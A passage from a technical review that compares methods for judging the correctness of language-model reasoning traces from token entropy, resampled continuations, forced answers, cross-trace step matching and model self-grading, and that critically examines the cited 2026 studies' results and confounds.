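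Liu, Liu and Ran (2026), in *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning*, looked more closely at where the signal lies. They trained a small convolutional network, NeuralConf, to predict from a trace's sequence of token confidences whether its final answer is correct, rather than fixing a formula in advance. The network's input includes neither the question nor the text of the trace. They took 1,200 questions each from GSM8K (school word problems), MATH (competition problems) and the science and mathematics subjects of MMLU (a multiple-choice examination). A 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 wrote 128 traces for each question. They used half of the questions for training, a quarter for validation and a quarter for testing, so no test question appeared in training.

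NeuralConf had a higher AUROC than tail confidence on all three benchmarks at every input length, from the last 4 tokens to the last 2,048. It generally improved as it received more of the trace, whereas tail confidence often levelled off or got worse. The order of the confidence values therefore contains information that their average loses. The researchers also slid a 64-token window along the traces to separate the effect of position from that of length. Windows nearer the end generally predicted correctness better. Inputs from the end were also generally more predictive than inputs of the same length from the beginning.

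Voting improved much less. With all 128 traces, NeuralConf's weights raised accuracy from 93.3% to 94.1% on GSM8K, from 94.7% to 94.9% on MATH and from 81.7% to 82.4% on MMLU. With 300 test questions per benchmark, that is about two questions on GSM8K and MMLU and fewer than one on MATH. One reason may be that the AUROC is pooled over many questions and partly reflects their difficulty. The majority vote was also correct on most questions already, which left little room for improvement.

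Keeping only the top 10% of traces by tail confidence lowered accuracy on MMLU from 81.7% to 74.7%. Liu and colleagues point out that this leaves only about 13 votes, compared with 51 in the DeepConf experiments. A vote among 13 randomly chosen traces would show how much of the loss comes from having fewer votes and how much from confident errors.

A fourth benchmark, ReClor, was harder for every score. Its multiple-choice reading and logic questions have tempting wrong options, so a coherent trace can still end at the wrong answer. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, NeuralConf and tail confidence were only modestly better than chance, whatever the input length. With a 7-billion-parameter model, NeuralConf did much better at almost every length, while tail confidence came close to it only with the longest inputs. Confidence scores that work on mathematics problems may therefore do only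 modestly better than chance on another kind of question, especially with a small model.

### Average entropy or instability

Studies disagree somewhat about whether the average level of uncertainty matters more than the way it changes. *REWIND* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that the mean entropy of a trace was a better predictor than either its highest token entropy or its largest increase in entropy between neighbouring tokens. *EDIS* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the mean entropies of correct and incorrect traces largely overlap and that a measure of instability separates the two groups better.

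| | Ding and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
| Benchmarks | MATH500 | GSM8K, MATH, AMC23, AIME24 |
| Temperature | 1.0 | 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0 |
| Traces | 9,951 | 26,356 |
| Traces left out | Empty ones | Those without an answer |
| AUROC of mean entropy | 0.746 | 0.673 |
| AUROC of the main alternative | 0.724 (largest increase) | 0.804 (EDIS) |

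The two results are compatible because the alternatives to the mean are different. A trace's largest increase is a single extreme value. EDIS counts unstable positions throughout the trace:

EDIS = ½ × (bursts + rebounds) × (1 + variance of token entropy)

A burst is a position from which entropy rises by more than a threshold over a fixed number of tokens. A rebound is a position where entropy exceeds its lowest value so far by more than a threshold. Rebounds are meant to catch false confidence followed by new doubt, but the formula does not require that pattern. Around half of all tokens have almost no entropy, so the lowest value so far drops close to zero within the first few tokens and stays there. From then on, the rebound count effectively counts high-entropy tokens.

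EDIS does not divide either of its counts by the length of the trace, so a trace that is twice as long with the same pattern has about twice the EDIS but the same mean entropy. If wrong traces tend to be longer, as they may well be on hard problems, part of EDIS's advantage comes from length alone. Comparing EDIS with total entropy, which also grows with length, would show how much of the advantage comes from instability.

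EDIS also improved the choice among answers to the same question. With 16 traces per question, a vote weighted by EDIS was right 60.6% of the time, compared with 50.9% for mean entropy, 51.7% for self-certainty and 46.2% for a plain majority vote. The weighting formula makes this comparison less direct. For EDIS and mean entropy, a trace's weight is 1 ÷ (score + 0.1). Zhu and colleagues describe a correct trace with an EDIS of 7.9 and a mean entropy of 0.16, and an incorrect one with 110.8 and 0.57. The correct trace gets about 14 times the weight of the incorrect one under EDIS, but only 2.6 times under mean entropy. Weighting by EDIS therefore comes closer to discarding traces with high scores, while weighting by mean entropy stays closer to a plain majority vote.

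The gains were largest for weak models. When Zhu and colleagues selected the eight most stable traces from 128 instead of using eight unselected ones, average accuracy rose from 29.9% to 54.5% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, but only from 58.8% to 62.2% for the stronger Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Some of the weak model's wrong traces had plainly broken down, which makes them easier to detect than plausible errors. The incorrect example above contains stray word fragments and Thai characters, which have high entropy and which any reader would notice.

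The same caution applies to the traces of Ding and colleagues. Their model solved 48% of the MATH500 problems at temperature 1.0, the setting used for the entropy study, compared with 67% at 0.25. Many of the wrong traces therefore probably came from unlucky sampling rather than from errors the model makes consistently.

Ding and colleagues also compared right and wrong traces for the same question. The model produced both on 463 questions, and the wrong traces had higher mean entropy over all tokens on 88.12% of them. The average increase was 112% and the median 84%. This comparison of group averages overstates how well entropy ranks two individual traces, because averaging removes much of the noise. For example, if a question has ten right and ten wrong traces whose entropies follow normal distributions with equal spread, a within-question AUROC of only 0.65 is enough for the wrong group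 to have the higher average 89% of the time.

Wrong traces had higher entropy on questions the model usually answered correctly than on those it usually got wrong. Errors are therefore hardest to detect by entropy on the questions where a majority vote fails, which limits what any entropy-based filter can correct.

Gwak and colleagues provide a partly independent test of instability. They average the entropy within each step and rescale the values in each trace to run from 0 to 1, which removes the trace's overall level of uncertainty and leaves the shape of its changes. They then count the changes between neighbouring steps that lie more than three standard deviations from the average change, and calculate the variance of the rescaled values. They find that successful traces are smooth from step to step but uneven as a whole.

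The first half of that finding is better supported. Choosing the trace with the fewest abrupt changes matched or beat the accuracy of an average trace in all 12 combinations of three models and four mathematics benchmarks. With the 7-billion-parameter model on AIME25, this method was 53% accurate, compared with 40% for an average trace and 27% for the trace with the most abrupt changes. Choosing the trace with the highest variance did worse than average in 5 of the 12 combinations. On HMMT25 with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the lowest-variance traces were right 27% of the time and the highest-variance traces 18%, the opposite of the general pattern. The count of abrupt changes tends to grow with the number of steps, so it has the same length problem as EDIS.

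Researchers similarly disagree about words such as "wait" and "however". Fu and colleagues associate repeated low-confidence tokens like these with disrupted reasoning and later errors. Gwak and colleagues observe that transition words may be more frequent in correct traces. Both remarks are based on looking at traces, not on controlled counts, and both could be true. Models probably produce these words more often on hard questions, which they also get wrong more often, so the words would be more common in wrong traces overall. Among traces for the same question, however, the words may be more common in correct traces because they can mark a check that catches a mistake. Comparing how often the words appear in correct and wrong traces for each question would test this explanation.

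### From a doubtful trace to a wrong step

Entropy often falls as a successful trace approaches its answer. On AIME25, Gwak and colleagues found that the average entropy of correct traces fluctuated at first, then settled and declined almost to zero, while that of incorrect traces stayed flat with occasional spikes. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *InfoDensity*, found a related pattern in ProcessBench, a set of mathematics solutions in which people have marked the first wrong step. They ran five models over these existing solutions, so the entropy measures how predictable the text was to each model, not how certain its writer was. Even with the last step excluded, since it usually states the answer, correct solutions ended with lower entropy than incorrect ones for every model and subset, although two Qwen3 models showed a weaker decline on some subsets.

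Both patterns are averages over many questions, and more of the correct traces come from easier questions. Part of the decline may therefore be due to easier questions rather than better reasoning.

The fall in entropy also doesn't identify the wrong step. Wei and colleagues compared each step's mean entropy with that of the step before, to test whether entropy falls less at the first wrong step than at correct ones. The AUROC was between 0.49 and 0.53 across all models and subsets, close to chance. So a score that predicts the final answer moderately well from the whole trace may contain almost no information about where the reasoning failed.

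Local changes in entropy can still show where a second attempt is worthwhile. Ding and colleagues' REWIND finds the token with the highest entropy, goes back to the largest entropy increase within the preceding five tokens, and rewrites the trace from the nearest earlier punctuation mark or line break. It then compares probabilities to decide whether to keep the new version. On MATH500, accuracy was 77.6% with this rule, 75.2% with a random starting point within the same short window, and 73.2% with a random break anywhere in the trace. The rewrite need not start at an error, because changing the approach just before the error can also lead to the right answer.

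After revision, the model still failed on about 22% of the problems. Ding and colleagues inspected these failures and found that a third of them, or 7.6% of all problems, were confident errors without a noticeable spike in entropy, so no entropy threshold would have flagged them.

### What reinforcement learning does to the signal

Reinforcement learning often lowers a model's entropy, which could make right and wrong traces harder to tell apart. The most direct evidence is from Zhu and colleagues, who followed a 1.5-billion-parameter model through 500 steps of training that rewarded correct answers. Throughout training, incorrect traces had on average 1.9 to 2.7 times as many spikes as correct ones. Selecting stable traces from a larger pool raised the best majority-vote accuracy during training from 59.1% to 62.1%, but the test set has only 40 problems, so the gain is about one problem.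 The ratio of average spike counts can also stay constant while the distributions overlap more, and 500 steps on a small model are weak evidence about the much longer training of current systems.

Comparisons between finished models are inconclusive. GPT-OSS-120B showed a clear entropy gap between right and wrong answers in Sharma and Chopra's experiments, but it lost accuracy on HMMT25 when Fu and colleagues kept only its most confident traces. A model can show such a gap on average across many questions and still make confident errors on a few.

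The risk is greater when entropy is itself part of the reward. InfoDensity, the training method of Wei and colleagues, replaces the entropy of each step with the highest entropy from that step to the end of the trace, and averages the results:

quality = 1 − (average of the replaced values ÷ log 20)

If four steps have entropies of 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, the replacement leaves them unchanged, so the average is 0.325 and the quality is 0.89. If the last step has an entropy of 0.5 instead, the values after replacement are 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, and the quality falls to 0.82. For traces with a correct answer, the reward is the quality multiplied by a factor that favours short traces. All other traces receive zero.

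This rule rewards a model for being certain when it is right but doesn't penalize it for being certain when it is wrong, whereas Wang and Zhang's reward penalizes confident errors more than uncertain ones. If training with InfoDensity made the model more certain in general, entropy would fall in wrong traces too, and more of them would pass a threshold chosen before training.

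## Agreement among continuations sampled from a step

Semantic entropy removes the effect of wording that makes token entropy hard to interpret. The method, which Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *STEP*, credit to Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, involves sampling several responses to one question, grouping those with the same meaning, and computing the entropy over the groups:

semantic entropy = −Σ (share of samples in group) × log (share of samples in group)

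Suppose a model gives the price of the jacket ten times without showing its working. It writes "$48" four times, "48 dollars" three times, "It costs $48" once and "$44" twice. The entropy is 1.28 if each distinct string counts as a different answer. Grouping the answers by meaning gives eight of $48 and two of $44, which lowers the entropy to 0.50.

### Why steps are harder to group than answers

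Grouping samples by meaning suits short answers, which usually either agree or conflict, but reasoning steps can differ without conflicting. After "The price is 60", a model might write "20% of 60 is 12", "60 × 0.8 = 48" or "The second cut applies to the sale price". Semantic entropy would be high because the three steps have different meanings, even though they all belong to the same correct solution.

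Grouping steps that are merely compatible does not work either. "Now take off the second cut" is compatible with both "20% of 60 is 12" and "20% of 80 is 16", but the two calculations contradict each other, so the three steps cannot form one group.

*Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) describes two further difficulties. A second trace for the same question may have different steps, so the third step of one may have no counterpart in the other. A step's meaning also depends on what came before it.

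To get around these problems, researchers resample only the next step, continue the trace to the end and compare final answers, make the model answer immediately after each step, or look for similar steps in other complete traces.

### Resampling the next step

To test whether reasoning models sound as certain as they are, Gani and colleagues measure the model's certainty at each step. They give the model the question and all the steps before the one being scored, then sample ten continuations of up to 200 tokens. The score is the share of continuations consistent with the step. Because every continuation starts from the same text, differences earlier in the trace cannot affect the comparison.

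To score step 3 of the jacket trace, "20% of 80 is 16", the model would generate ten continuations from the end of step 2. If three take 20% of 80 and seven take 20% of 60, step 3 scores 0.3.

This score measures how typical a step is for the model, and a model can take similar steps each time on questions it usually gets wrong. On AIME problems, an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had an accuracy of 62.8% and an average consistency of 0.73. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields, its accuracy fell to 6.3%, but its consistency only fell to 0.65. QwQ-32B showed a similar pattern, with an accuracy of 86.9% and a consistency of 0.79 on AIME, compared with 11.2% and 0.70 on Humanity's Last Exam.

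These are averages, so the scores might still distinguish right from wrong steps within a trace. The study compares the scores with how the steps are worded, but not with whether they are correct. A step's consistency had a rank correlation of only 0.16 with how decisive the step sounds, compared with 0.45 for DeepConf's token confidence. So confident wording is a poor guide to whether the model would write the same step again.

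### Rolling out to the final answer

Final answers are much easier to group than steps. One can therefore sample rollouts from a prefix and compute the entropy of their answers. This quantity is called conditional answer entropy. Suppose that ten rollouts from step 2 of the jacket trace and ten from step 3 end as follows:

| Rollouts start after | End at 48 | End at 44 | Answer entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
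| Step 2, "The price is 60" | 7 | 3 | −(0.7 × log 0.7 + 0.3 × log 0.3) = 0.61 |
| Step 3, "20% of 80 is 16" | 1 | 9 | −(0.1 × log 0.1 + 0.9 × log 0.9) = 0.33 |

Step 3 makes the model more certain of a wrong answer. The estimated success probability falls from 0.7 to 0.1, but unlike entropy, it can't be calculated without the right answer. With an answer key, the same rollouts can also provide training labels for process reward models. If the model corrected the wrong base half the time, the rollouts from step 3 would split evenly between the two answers, five each, and the entropy would rise to 0.69. An error can therefore raise or lower answer entropy, depending on how often the model corrects it.

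On average, answer entropy falls during a trace whether or not the reasoning is sound. Rollouts from step 2 include every way the model might continue. Suppose a third of them take 20% of 80, and a tenth of that third end at 48. The other two thirds take 20% of 60, and all of them end at 48. Overall, 70% end at 48, as in the table. Once the model has made either choice, its answers vary less than they did before. If the sampling settings stay the same, the average entropy after the next step cannot exceed the entropy before it. This is true even of a model that is always wrong, so a downward trend alone is not evidence of sound reasoning.

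### The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption

Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues (2026), in *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption*, ask when falling answer entropy does indicate progress towards the right answer. Their condition concerns only the extensions of a prefix that reduce answer entropy. Among these, the log-probability of the right answer must rise on average:

average of [log P(right answer after extension) − log P(right answer before)] > 0

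The condition averages over questions and the model's traces, so it allows individual exceptions such as step 3 of the jacket trace. At that step, the log-probability changes by log(0.1 ÷ 0.7), or −1.95. Outweighing that loss would take six extensions that each raise the probability from 0.5 to 0.7.

This condition is hard to meet. Across everything a model might write next, the average probability of the right answer equals its probability before the continuation. Because a logarithm falls more for a loss in probability than it rises for an equal gain, the average log-probability cannot rise. After step 2 of the jacket trace, two thirds of the continuations raise the log-probability by 0.36 and one third lower it by 1.95, for an average change of −0.41. The condition can therefore hold only if the losses occur mainly in continuations that do not reduce entropy, so the model's errors must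 tend to leave it less certain. At this point in the jacket trace, both choices reduce entropy, so the condition fails.

Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues expect the difference to come from training. A model trained only to predict text learns how reasoning leads to the answers in that text, whether or not those answers are right. Fine-tuning on correct solutions teaches the model to associate reasoning with correct answers, and reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers strengthens this association.

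Estimating the gain at every step would have taken too much computation, so they tested the assumption indirectly. They chose evenly spaced points in each trace, sampled 16 rollouts from each with a limit of 600 tokens, and calculated the correlation along the trace between answer entropy and the negative log-probability of the right answer. A positive coefficient means the right answer becomes more probable as entropy falls. The study covered sixteen open models and four benchmarks. The table shows some of the results for GSM8K, ARC (multiple-choice science questions) and the algebra problems in MATH. Base models have had no training beyond text prediction.

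| Model | GSM8K | ARC | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | −0.32 | −0.03 | −0.39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base | −0.30 | −0.10 | −0.62 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instruction-tuned | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.51 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, base | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, instruction-tuned | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| 7B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 0.80 | 0.78 | −0.77 |

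Instruction tuning raised the coefficient in all these pairs. The Qwen base models are exceptions to the claim that base models lack the alignment, since their coefficients were already clearly positive on GSM8K and ARC. In a more controlled experiment, the coefficient of the base version of Gemma-2-2B went from negative to positive during fine-tuning on GSM8K solutions. Shuffling the tokens in each prefix reduced the coefficient of an instruction-tuned Qwen model from 0.74 to about zero, so prefix length alone does not explain the effect.

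Much of this pattern may reflect accuracy. With two competing answers, entropy is highest when each has a probability of 0.5. Making the right answer more probable therefore reduces entropy if its probability is above 0.5, which gives a positive coefficient, and increases entropy if its probability is below 0.5, which gives a negative one. So a model that is usually right will tend to have a positive coefficient, and a model that is usually wrong will tend to have a negative one. Fine-tuning on correct solutions presumably also makes the model more accurate, so the Gemma experiment does not separate the two explanations.

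The paper predicts that the assumption will fail for base models, for unfamiliar or adversarial questions, and for problems too hard for the model. It attributes the low coefficients on MATH to difficulty. For the model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the 600-token limit may also have contributed, because such models often write far more than that before answering. The study grouped all outputs without a readable answer into one answer category, so a set of rollouts that all reached the limit before answering would have an entropy of zero.

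### Forcing an answer after each step

STEP, a method from Yu and colleagues, scores each step without rollouts. It cuts a finished trace after the step, adds the words "Final Answer:", and computes the model's next-token probabilities once. It applies to multiple-choice questions, so it keeps only the probabilities of the option letters and rescales them to sum to 1. The step's score is the rescaled probability of the option that the model eventually chose.

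A forced answer can differ from the answer a rollout would reach. After "The price is 60", a model may guess badly if it must answer immediately, but still reliably reach 48 if it can finish the calculation. The forced probability measures how far the model has already settled on its eventual answer.

STEP combines the step scores into a trace score by averaging them. The version that did best gives later steps more weight:

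weight of step i = exp(β × i ÷ number of steps)

Suppose the jacket question had four options and the probabilities of 44, the model's eventual answer, were 0.25, 0.30, 0.90 and 0.99 after steps 1 to 4. The plain average is 0.61, and the weighted average with β = 5 is 0.92. The weighting raises this wrong trace's score because the model was almost certain of 44 once it had made the error.

On four multiple-choice benchmarks and two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, the weighted score predicted correct answers with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.92. Token entropy averaged over the whole output reached 0.49 to 0.59. A simpler version of the score, which only counts the steps after which the eventual answer was the most probable option, reached 0.65 to 0.87, so using the exact probabilities helps.

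It is less clear whether the earlier steps help. The AUROC on the 8-billion-parameter model levelled off once β reached about 5 to 10. With β = 10 and five steps, the last step has 86% of the weight, so the forced answer after it might do about as well alone. Yu and colleagues did not compare STEP with a method that samples several answers. They also used one trace per question, so each pair of traces behind these AUROCs comes from two different questions, and differences in difficulty may explain part of the result. The AUROCs that Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues computed for answer entropy have the same limitation.

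### Comparing steps across whole traces

Liu and colleagues distinguish a model's certainty from a step's reliability, and propose Stepwise Confidence Attribution for models that return only text. They sample 20 complete traces per question, use an answer key to find those with the right final answer, and score each step by how well it matches the steps in those traces. The idea is that correct solutions vary in wording and order but tend to reach the same intermediate results.

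NIBS, the simpler of the two methods, compares a step with every step of a correct trace, takes the maximum or mean similarity, and averages the result over all the correct traces. The similarity is either the cosine between numerical representations of the two steps or the output of a language model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another (entailment). The choice of measure matters for steps such as "20% of 80 is 16" and "20% of 60 is 12", which have almost the same wording but different content.

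GIBS, the second method, represents a trace as a graph in which each step has a result and links to the steps it depends on. It finds the largest part that this graph shares with the graph of each correct trace, and treats a step as more reliable the more often it belongs to the shared part. A small neural network trained on 2,000 graphs learns to predict this reliability and can then score a new trace without comparing it to others. When used this way, GIBS works more like a trained step scorer than a measure of agreement.

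Liu and colleagues tested both methods on GSM8K, MATH and MoreHopQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. GPT-4o, with the right answer in its prompt, labelled whether each step was correct. The table gives the range of AUROC across three models.

| Step score | GSM8K | MoreHopQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 0.41–0.52 | 0.55–0.61 | 0.51–0.52 |
| NIBS, maximum cosine | 0.35–0.53 | 0.34–0.38 | 0.34–0.43 |
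| NIBS, maximum entailment | 0.66–0.75 | 0.49–0.67 | 0.52–0.60 |
| GIBS | 0.69–0.79 | 0.65–0.81 | 0.58–0.69 |

GIBS had the highest AUROC in seven of the nine model-dataset combinations. The maximum cosine was usually worse than chance, so wrong steps tended to have closer matches in correct traces than right steps did. The expected calibration error of GIBS was between 0.18 and 0.41, although the paper describes its scores as well calibrated.

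The advantage of GIBS also depends on the format of the traces. In the main experiments, the models wrote their reasoning as graphs. On PRM800K, a set of ordinary solutions with human-labeled steps, NIBS with mean entailment reached 0.82 and GIBS only 0.66.

Errors that follow from an earlier error may be easier to detect than the first one. When Liu and colleagues kept only the first wrong step of each MoreHopQA trace, GIBS still had an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.79, but token entropy matched it on Phi-4-Reasoning, at 0.68. People also identified the wrong step in 50 wrong traces from each of two models. That step had the lowest GIBS score in 30 of the 50 traces from Phi-4-Reasoning and 40 of the 50 from a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

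The scores can also guide a second attempt. One MoreHopQA question depends on the founding year of a literary magazine's publisher, but the model used the magazine's founding year. GIBS gave the early steps low scores, and the model answered correctly after seeing those scores. On questions that models first answered wrongly, feedback with step scores improved the rate of successful correction by up to 13.5% compared with telling them only that the answer was wrong.

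This comparison does not isolate the value of the scores, because the models with step feedback also received their previous trace, while the others received only their previous answer. Showing the trace with randomly chosen steps flagged would be a better control. Both groups were also told that their answer was wrong, which requires an answer key or some other check.

The method's reference traces also depend on an answer key, so Liu and colleagues tried two replacements on MoreHopQA: traces that agree with the majority vote, and all traces regardless of answer.

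| Reference traces | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 32B | Phi-4-Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct by answer key | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| In agreement with majority vote | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| All traces | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.55 |

The majority vote worked almost as well as the answer key for Phi-4-Reasoning, where about 80% of the traces the vote selected were correct according to the key. For Llama, about 28% were correct, and the AUROC fell accordingly. Without a key, the method is least reliable on questions where the majority is wrong.

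### A shared error and an unusual correct step

Suppose a model makes the same error every time, taking 20% of the original price. All ten continuations from step 2 agree with step 3, so it scores 1. All rollouts end at 44, so the answer entropy is zero even before the error appears in the trace. A forced answer soon settles on 44, and the majority vote selects only traces that contain the error. With an answer key, NIBS cannot produce a score because it has no correct traces to compare with. Sampling the same model again cannot reveal the error, because every sample contains it.

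A milder version of the same problem occurs when a model rarely solves a question. If it succeeds 5% of the time, there is a 36% chance that none of 20 traces will be correct.

Suppose the model writes, "The two cuts leave 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6 of the price." This step is correct but may be rare. If a continuation must make the same claim to count as consistent, resampling the next step gives it a low score. Rollouts can give it a higher score, since they can all end at 48 even if the step is unusual.

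Liu and colleagues argue that a creative step can still score highly if it appears in at least one correct trace, but their formulas do not guarantee this because both methods average over all the correct traces. A step that matches one of ten correct traces perfectly and the others not at all would score 0.1. Among the 20% of steps with the lowest GIBS scores, they found that 14.8% to 21.6% were correct, depending on the model and dataset. Most of these steps were therefore incorrect, but the check does not show how often correct steps score low because they are unusual.

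### The cost in samples

Resampling the next step ten times at every step of a long trace would take a lot of compute, so Gani and colleagues score at most 20 steps per trace. This still requires up to 200 continuations and 40,000 tokens. They found that scoring 20 steps gave nearly the same dataset averages as scoring 100. But the limit is a serious drawback for finding an error in a single trace, because most steps of a long trace receive no score.

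Full rollouts take more computation. For a trace of 10,000 tokens, 16 rollouts from each of ten evenly spaced points would take roughly 800,000 tokens, assuming each rollout is about as long as the rest of the trace. The experiments of Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues took around 1,000 hours on A100 graphics processors, even with the 600-token limit. Comparing 20 whole traces of this length would take about 200,000 tokens, and the same traces can be used to score every step of all 20. STEP generates no new text and needs only one extra computation per step.

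Fewer samples make the scores less precise. If a model reaches a second answer 17% of the time, 16 rollouts will still all agree on the first about 5% of the time. For GIBS with Phi-4-Reasoning on MoreHopQA, the AUROC was 0.60 with 5 or 10 traces per question, 0.66 with 15 or 20, and 0.67 with 25.

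## Language models grading their own steps

Asking a language model whether a step is correct takes much less compute than resampling, which generates many continuations for each step. It also works when a provider returns only text. The grader can be the model that wrote the trace or a different one.

### Four ways to ask

A model can state a number for each step as it writes. A prompt for this might read:

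> Solve the problem with one step per line. After each step, write the chance, from 0 to 100, that the step is correct.

At step 3 of the jacket trace, the model would then have only the question and steps 1 to 3. If it grades the steps after finishing, it also has the later steps and the answer. Later steps can expose an error by leading to an absurd result, but they can also make the error look reasonable by building on it. *CALIBER* (2026) draws a similar distinction for whole answers. Confidence stated before the reasoning can only estimate whether the model will solve the problem, while confidence stated afterwards concerns one particular answer.

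A critique names the first error instead of grading every step:

> Here is a problem and a solution in numbered steps. Reply with the number of the first incorrect step, or 0 if all steps are correct.

Some grading prompts reveal that the reasoning contains an error. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026) uses a prompt that includes the fact that the final answer is wrong, so the model only has to find where the error began. Results from such a prompt do not apply to ordinary use, where the grader must first decide whether there is an error.

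The last option is to ask a yes-or-no question and use the probabilities of the two replies. *EpiCaR* (2026) does this for final answers, and the same formula works for a step:

confidence = P(yes) ÷ (P(yes) + P(no))

Suppose we ask a model whether step 3 is correct, and it gives "yes" a probability of 0.72, "no" 0.18 and all other tokens 0.10. Counting only "yes" and "no", the confidence is 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.18) = 0.80. This score can rank two steps even if the model would answer "yes" for both. Like token entropy, it requires access to the model's probabilities, but it reflects the model's judgement of the step, while token entropy reflects the choice of words in the step.

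### Calculator problems and dialogues

Mavi and colleagues compared stated confidence with six other scoring methods on two tasks. They fine-tuned an 11-billion-parameter Llama model to solve GSM8K math problems with a calculator, in about five steps each, and to answer questions about a text in CoQA, a set of dialogues that average 13.5 questions each. Each method scored either the whole response or one step at a time, given the steps before it. GPT-5 labelled the responses using reference answers and steps. The researchers checked 100 samples from each dataset by hand and found that more than 96% of the labels were correct.

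The table gives the AUROC of each score.

| Score | GSM8K, response | GSM8K, step | CoQA, response | CoQA, step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's stated confidence | 0.556 | 0.546 | 0.502 | 0.624 |
| Llama with a grading prompt | 0.586 | 0.676 | 0.522 | 0.613 |
| GPT-4.1-mini with a grading prompt | 0.880 | 0.670 | 0.548 | 0.665 |
| Trained regression scorer | 0.843 | 0.907 | 0.689 | 0.952 |
| Preference-based reward model | 0.450 | – | 0.381 | 0.493 |
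| Self-certainty | 0.649 | 0.395 | 0.523 | 0.849 |
| Classifier on the agent's activations | 0.608 | 0.750 | 0.792 | 0.919 |

In the paper, "PRM" stands for "preference-based reward model", not "process reward model". The model learned from pairs of responses to prefer the one with the correct answer, so its poor results are not evidence about models trained to score steps.

Stated confidence was near chance on GSM8K because the agent hardly ever expressed doubt. Around nine in ten errors had the highest confidence it ever stated, so any threshold that didn't flag everything caught at most 10% of the errors with step scores and 13% with response scores. The rare lower scores were informative. An AUROC of 0.546 with 10% of the errors below the top score implies that only about 1% of the correct cases were below it. Measured against final answers, the stated confidence had an ECE of about 0.31.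 The agent answered 65.6% of the problems correctly, so always claiming certainty would have given an ECE of 0.34.

The regression scorer is the same kind of Llama model, modified to output a single number instead of text and trained further on labelled responses. At a threshold that caught 90% of errors, its step scores raised false alarms on 31% of the correct cases in GSM8K and 17% in CoQA. It also did well on a private set of questions about clinical notes, with an AUROC of 0.940. It was trained on data from the agent it was grading, which gave it an advantage over the models that were only prompted.

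GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.880 on whole GSM8K responses but only 0.670 on single steps. Mavi and colleagues attribute its strength on this task to better reasoning, but that does not explain the drop. GPT-4.1-mini can probably solve most of these problems itself and compare the result with the agent's answer. A single formula is harder to judge because its purpose may become clear only later. Self-certainty fell even further, to below chance. The researchers suspect that the calculator's output, which becomes part of the text, distorts the agent's probabilities.

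Scoring by step appears to do better in the CoQA columns, but the columns may not measure the same task. The paper suggests flagging a response if any of its steps looks doubtful, but it does not make clear whether the step-level AUROCs are calculated over steps or whole responses. The difference matters because 81.2% of the agent's individual replies were correct but only 16.1% of its dialogues were correct throughout, so finding a wrong reply is quite a different problem from finding a dialogue with at least one wrong reply.

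Of the 60 GSM8K problems that the agent answered correctly through wrong reasoning, the regression scorer flagged 60% when it scored each step and 36.7% when it scored the whole response. In the same order, prompted Llama flagged 40% and 13.3%, the activation classifier 26.7% and 16.7%, and self-certainty 21.7% and 13.3%. GPT-4.1-mini again did better on whole responses, flagging 30% by step and 50% by response. Since all of these final answers were right, its flags cannot have depended only on whether the final answer was right. The agent's stated confidence flagged none by step and 5% by response. These rates depend on the thresholds, and the paper does not give the corresponding false alarm rates.

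### Confident wording and internal confidence

Traces also contain signs of confidence that nobody asked for, such as "clearly" or "I'm not sure about this". A reader may treat these as grades. Gani and colleagues had a language model rate how decisive each step sounds, from 0 to 1, and compared the ratings with three estimates of internal confidence. Two are DeepConf's token confidence and the agreement among resampled continuations. The third, called RCC, combines token probabilities with information from the model's hidden states and carries part of each step's value over to the next. For each step,

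faithfulness = 1 − |decisiveness − internal confidence|

For the two reasoning models studied most closely, faithfulness averaged between 0.66 and 0.78 over five datasets, depending on the model and the estimate. These scores are less impressive than they seem, because a model can score well without varying its wording at all. If internal confidence were spread evenly between 0.6 and 0.9 and the wording of every step had a decisiveness of 0.75, the average gap would be only 0.075 and the faithfulness 0.925.

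Rank correlation avoids this problem. Across steps, decisiveness correlated at only 0.21 with RCC, nearly as weakly as with resampling. Across whole traces, its correlation was 0.63 with token confidence and 0.10 with resampling. The three estimates also disagree with one another, so there may be no single internal confidence for the wording to match.

Training on reasoning traces made models sound less certain but did not reliably lower their internal confidence. After an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was trained on traces from DeepSeek-R1, its average decisiveness on graduate-level questions fell from 0.80 to 0.46, while its RCC rose from 0.84 to 0.89 and its token confidence rose from 0.74 to 0.79. In a similar experiment with a Qwen model, decisiveness fell from 0.96 to 0.58, RCC rose slightly, and token confidence fell from 0.91 to 0.82. Models may use phrases such as "wait" and "let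 me check" partly because they imitate the training text.

Prompts that ask a model to express its uncertainty honestly improved accuracy but left average faithfulness almost unchanged. Towards the end of a trace, faithfulness rose for QwQ-32B and fell slightly for the 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

Models can also state a numerical confidence and then not act on it. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* that models almost never declined to answer, even when their stated confidence and a large penalty for errors made declining the better choice.

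### Finding the first error

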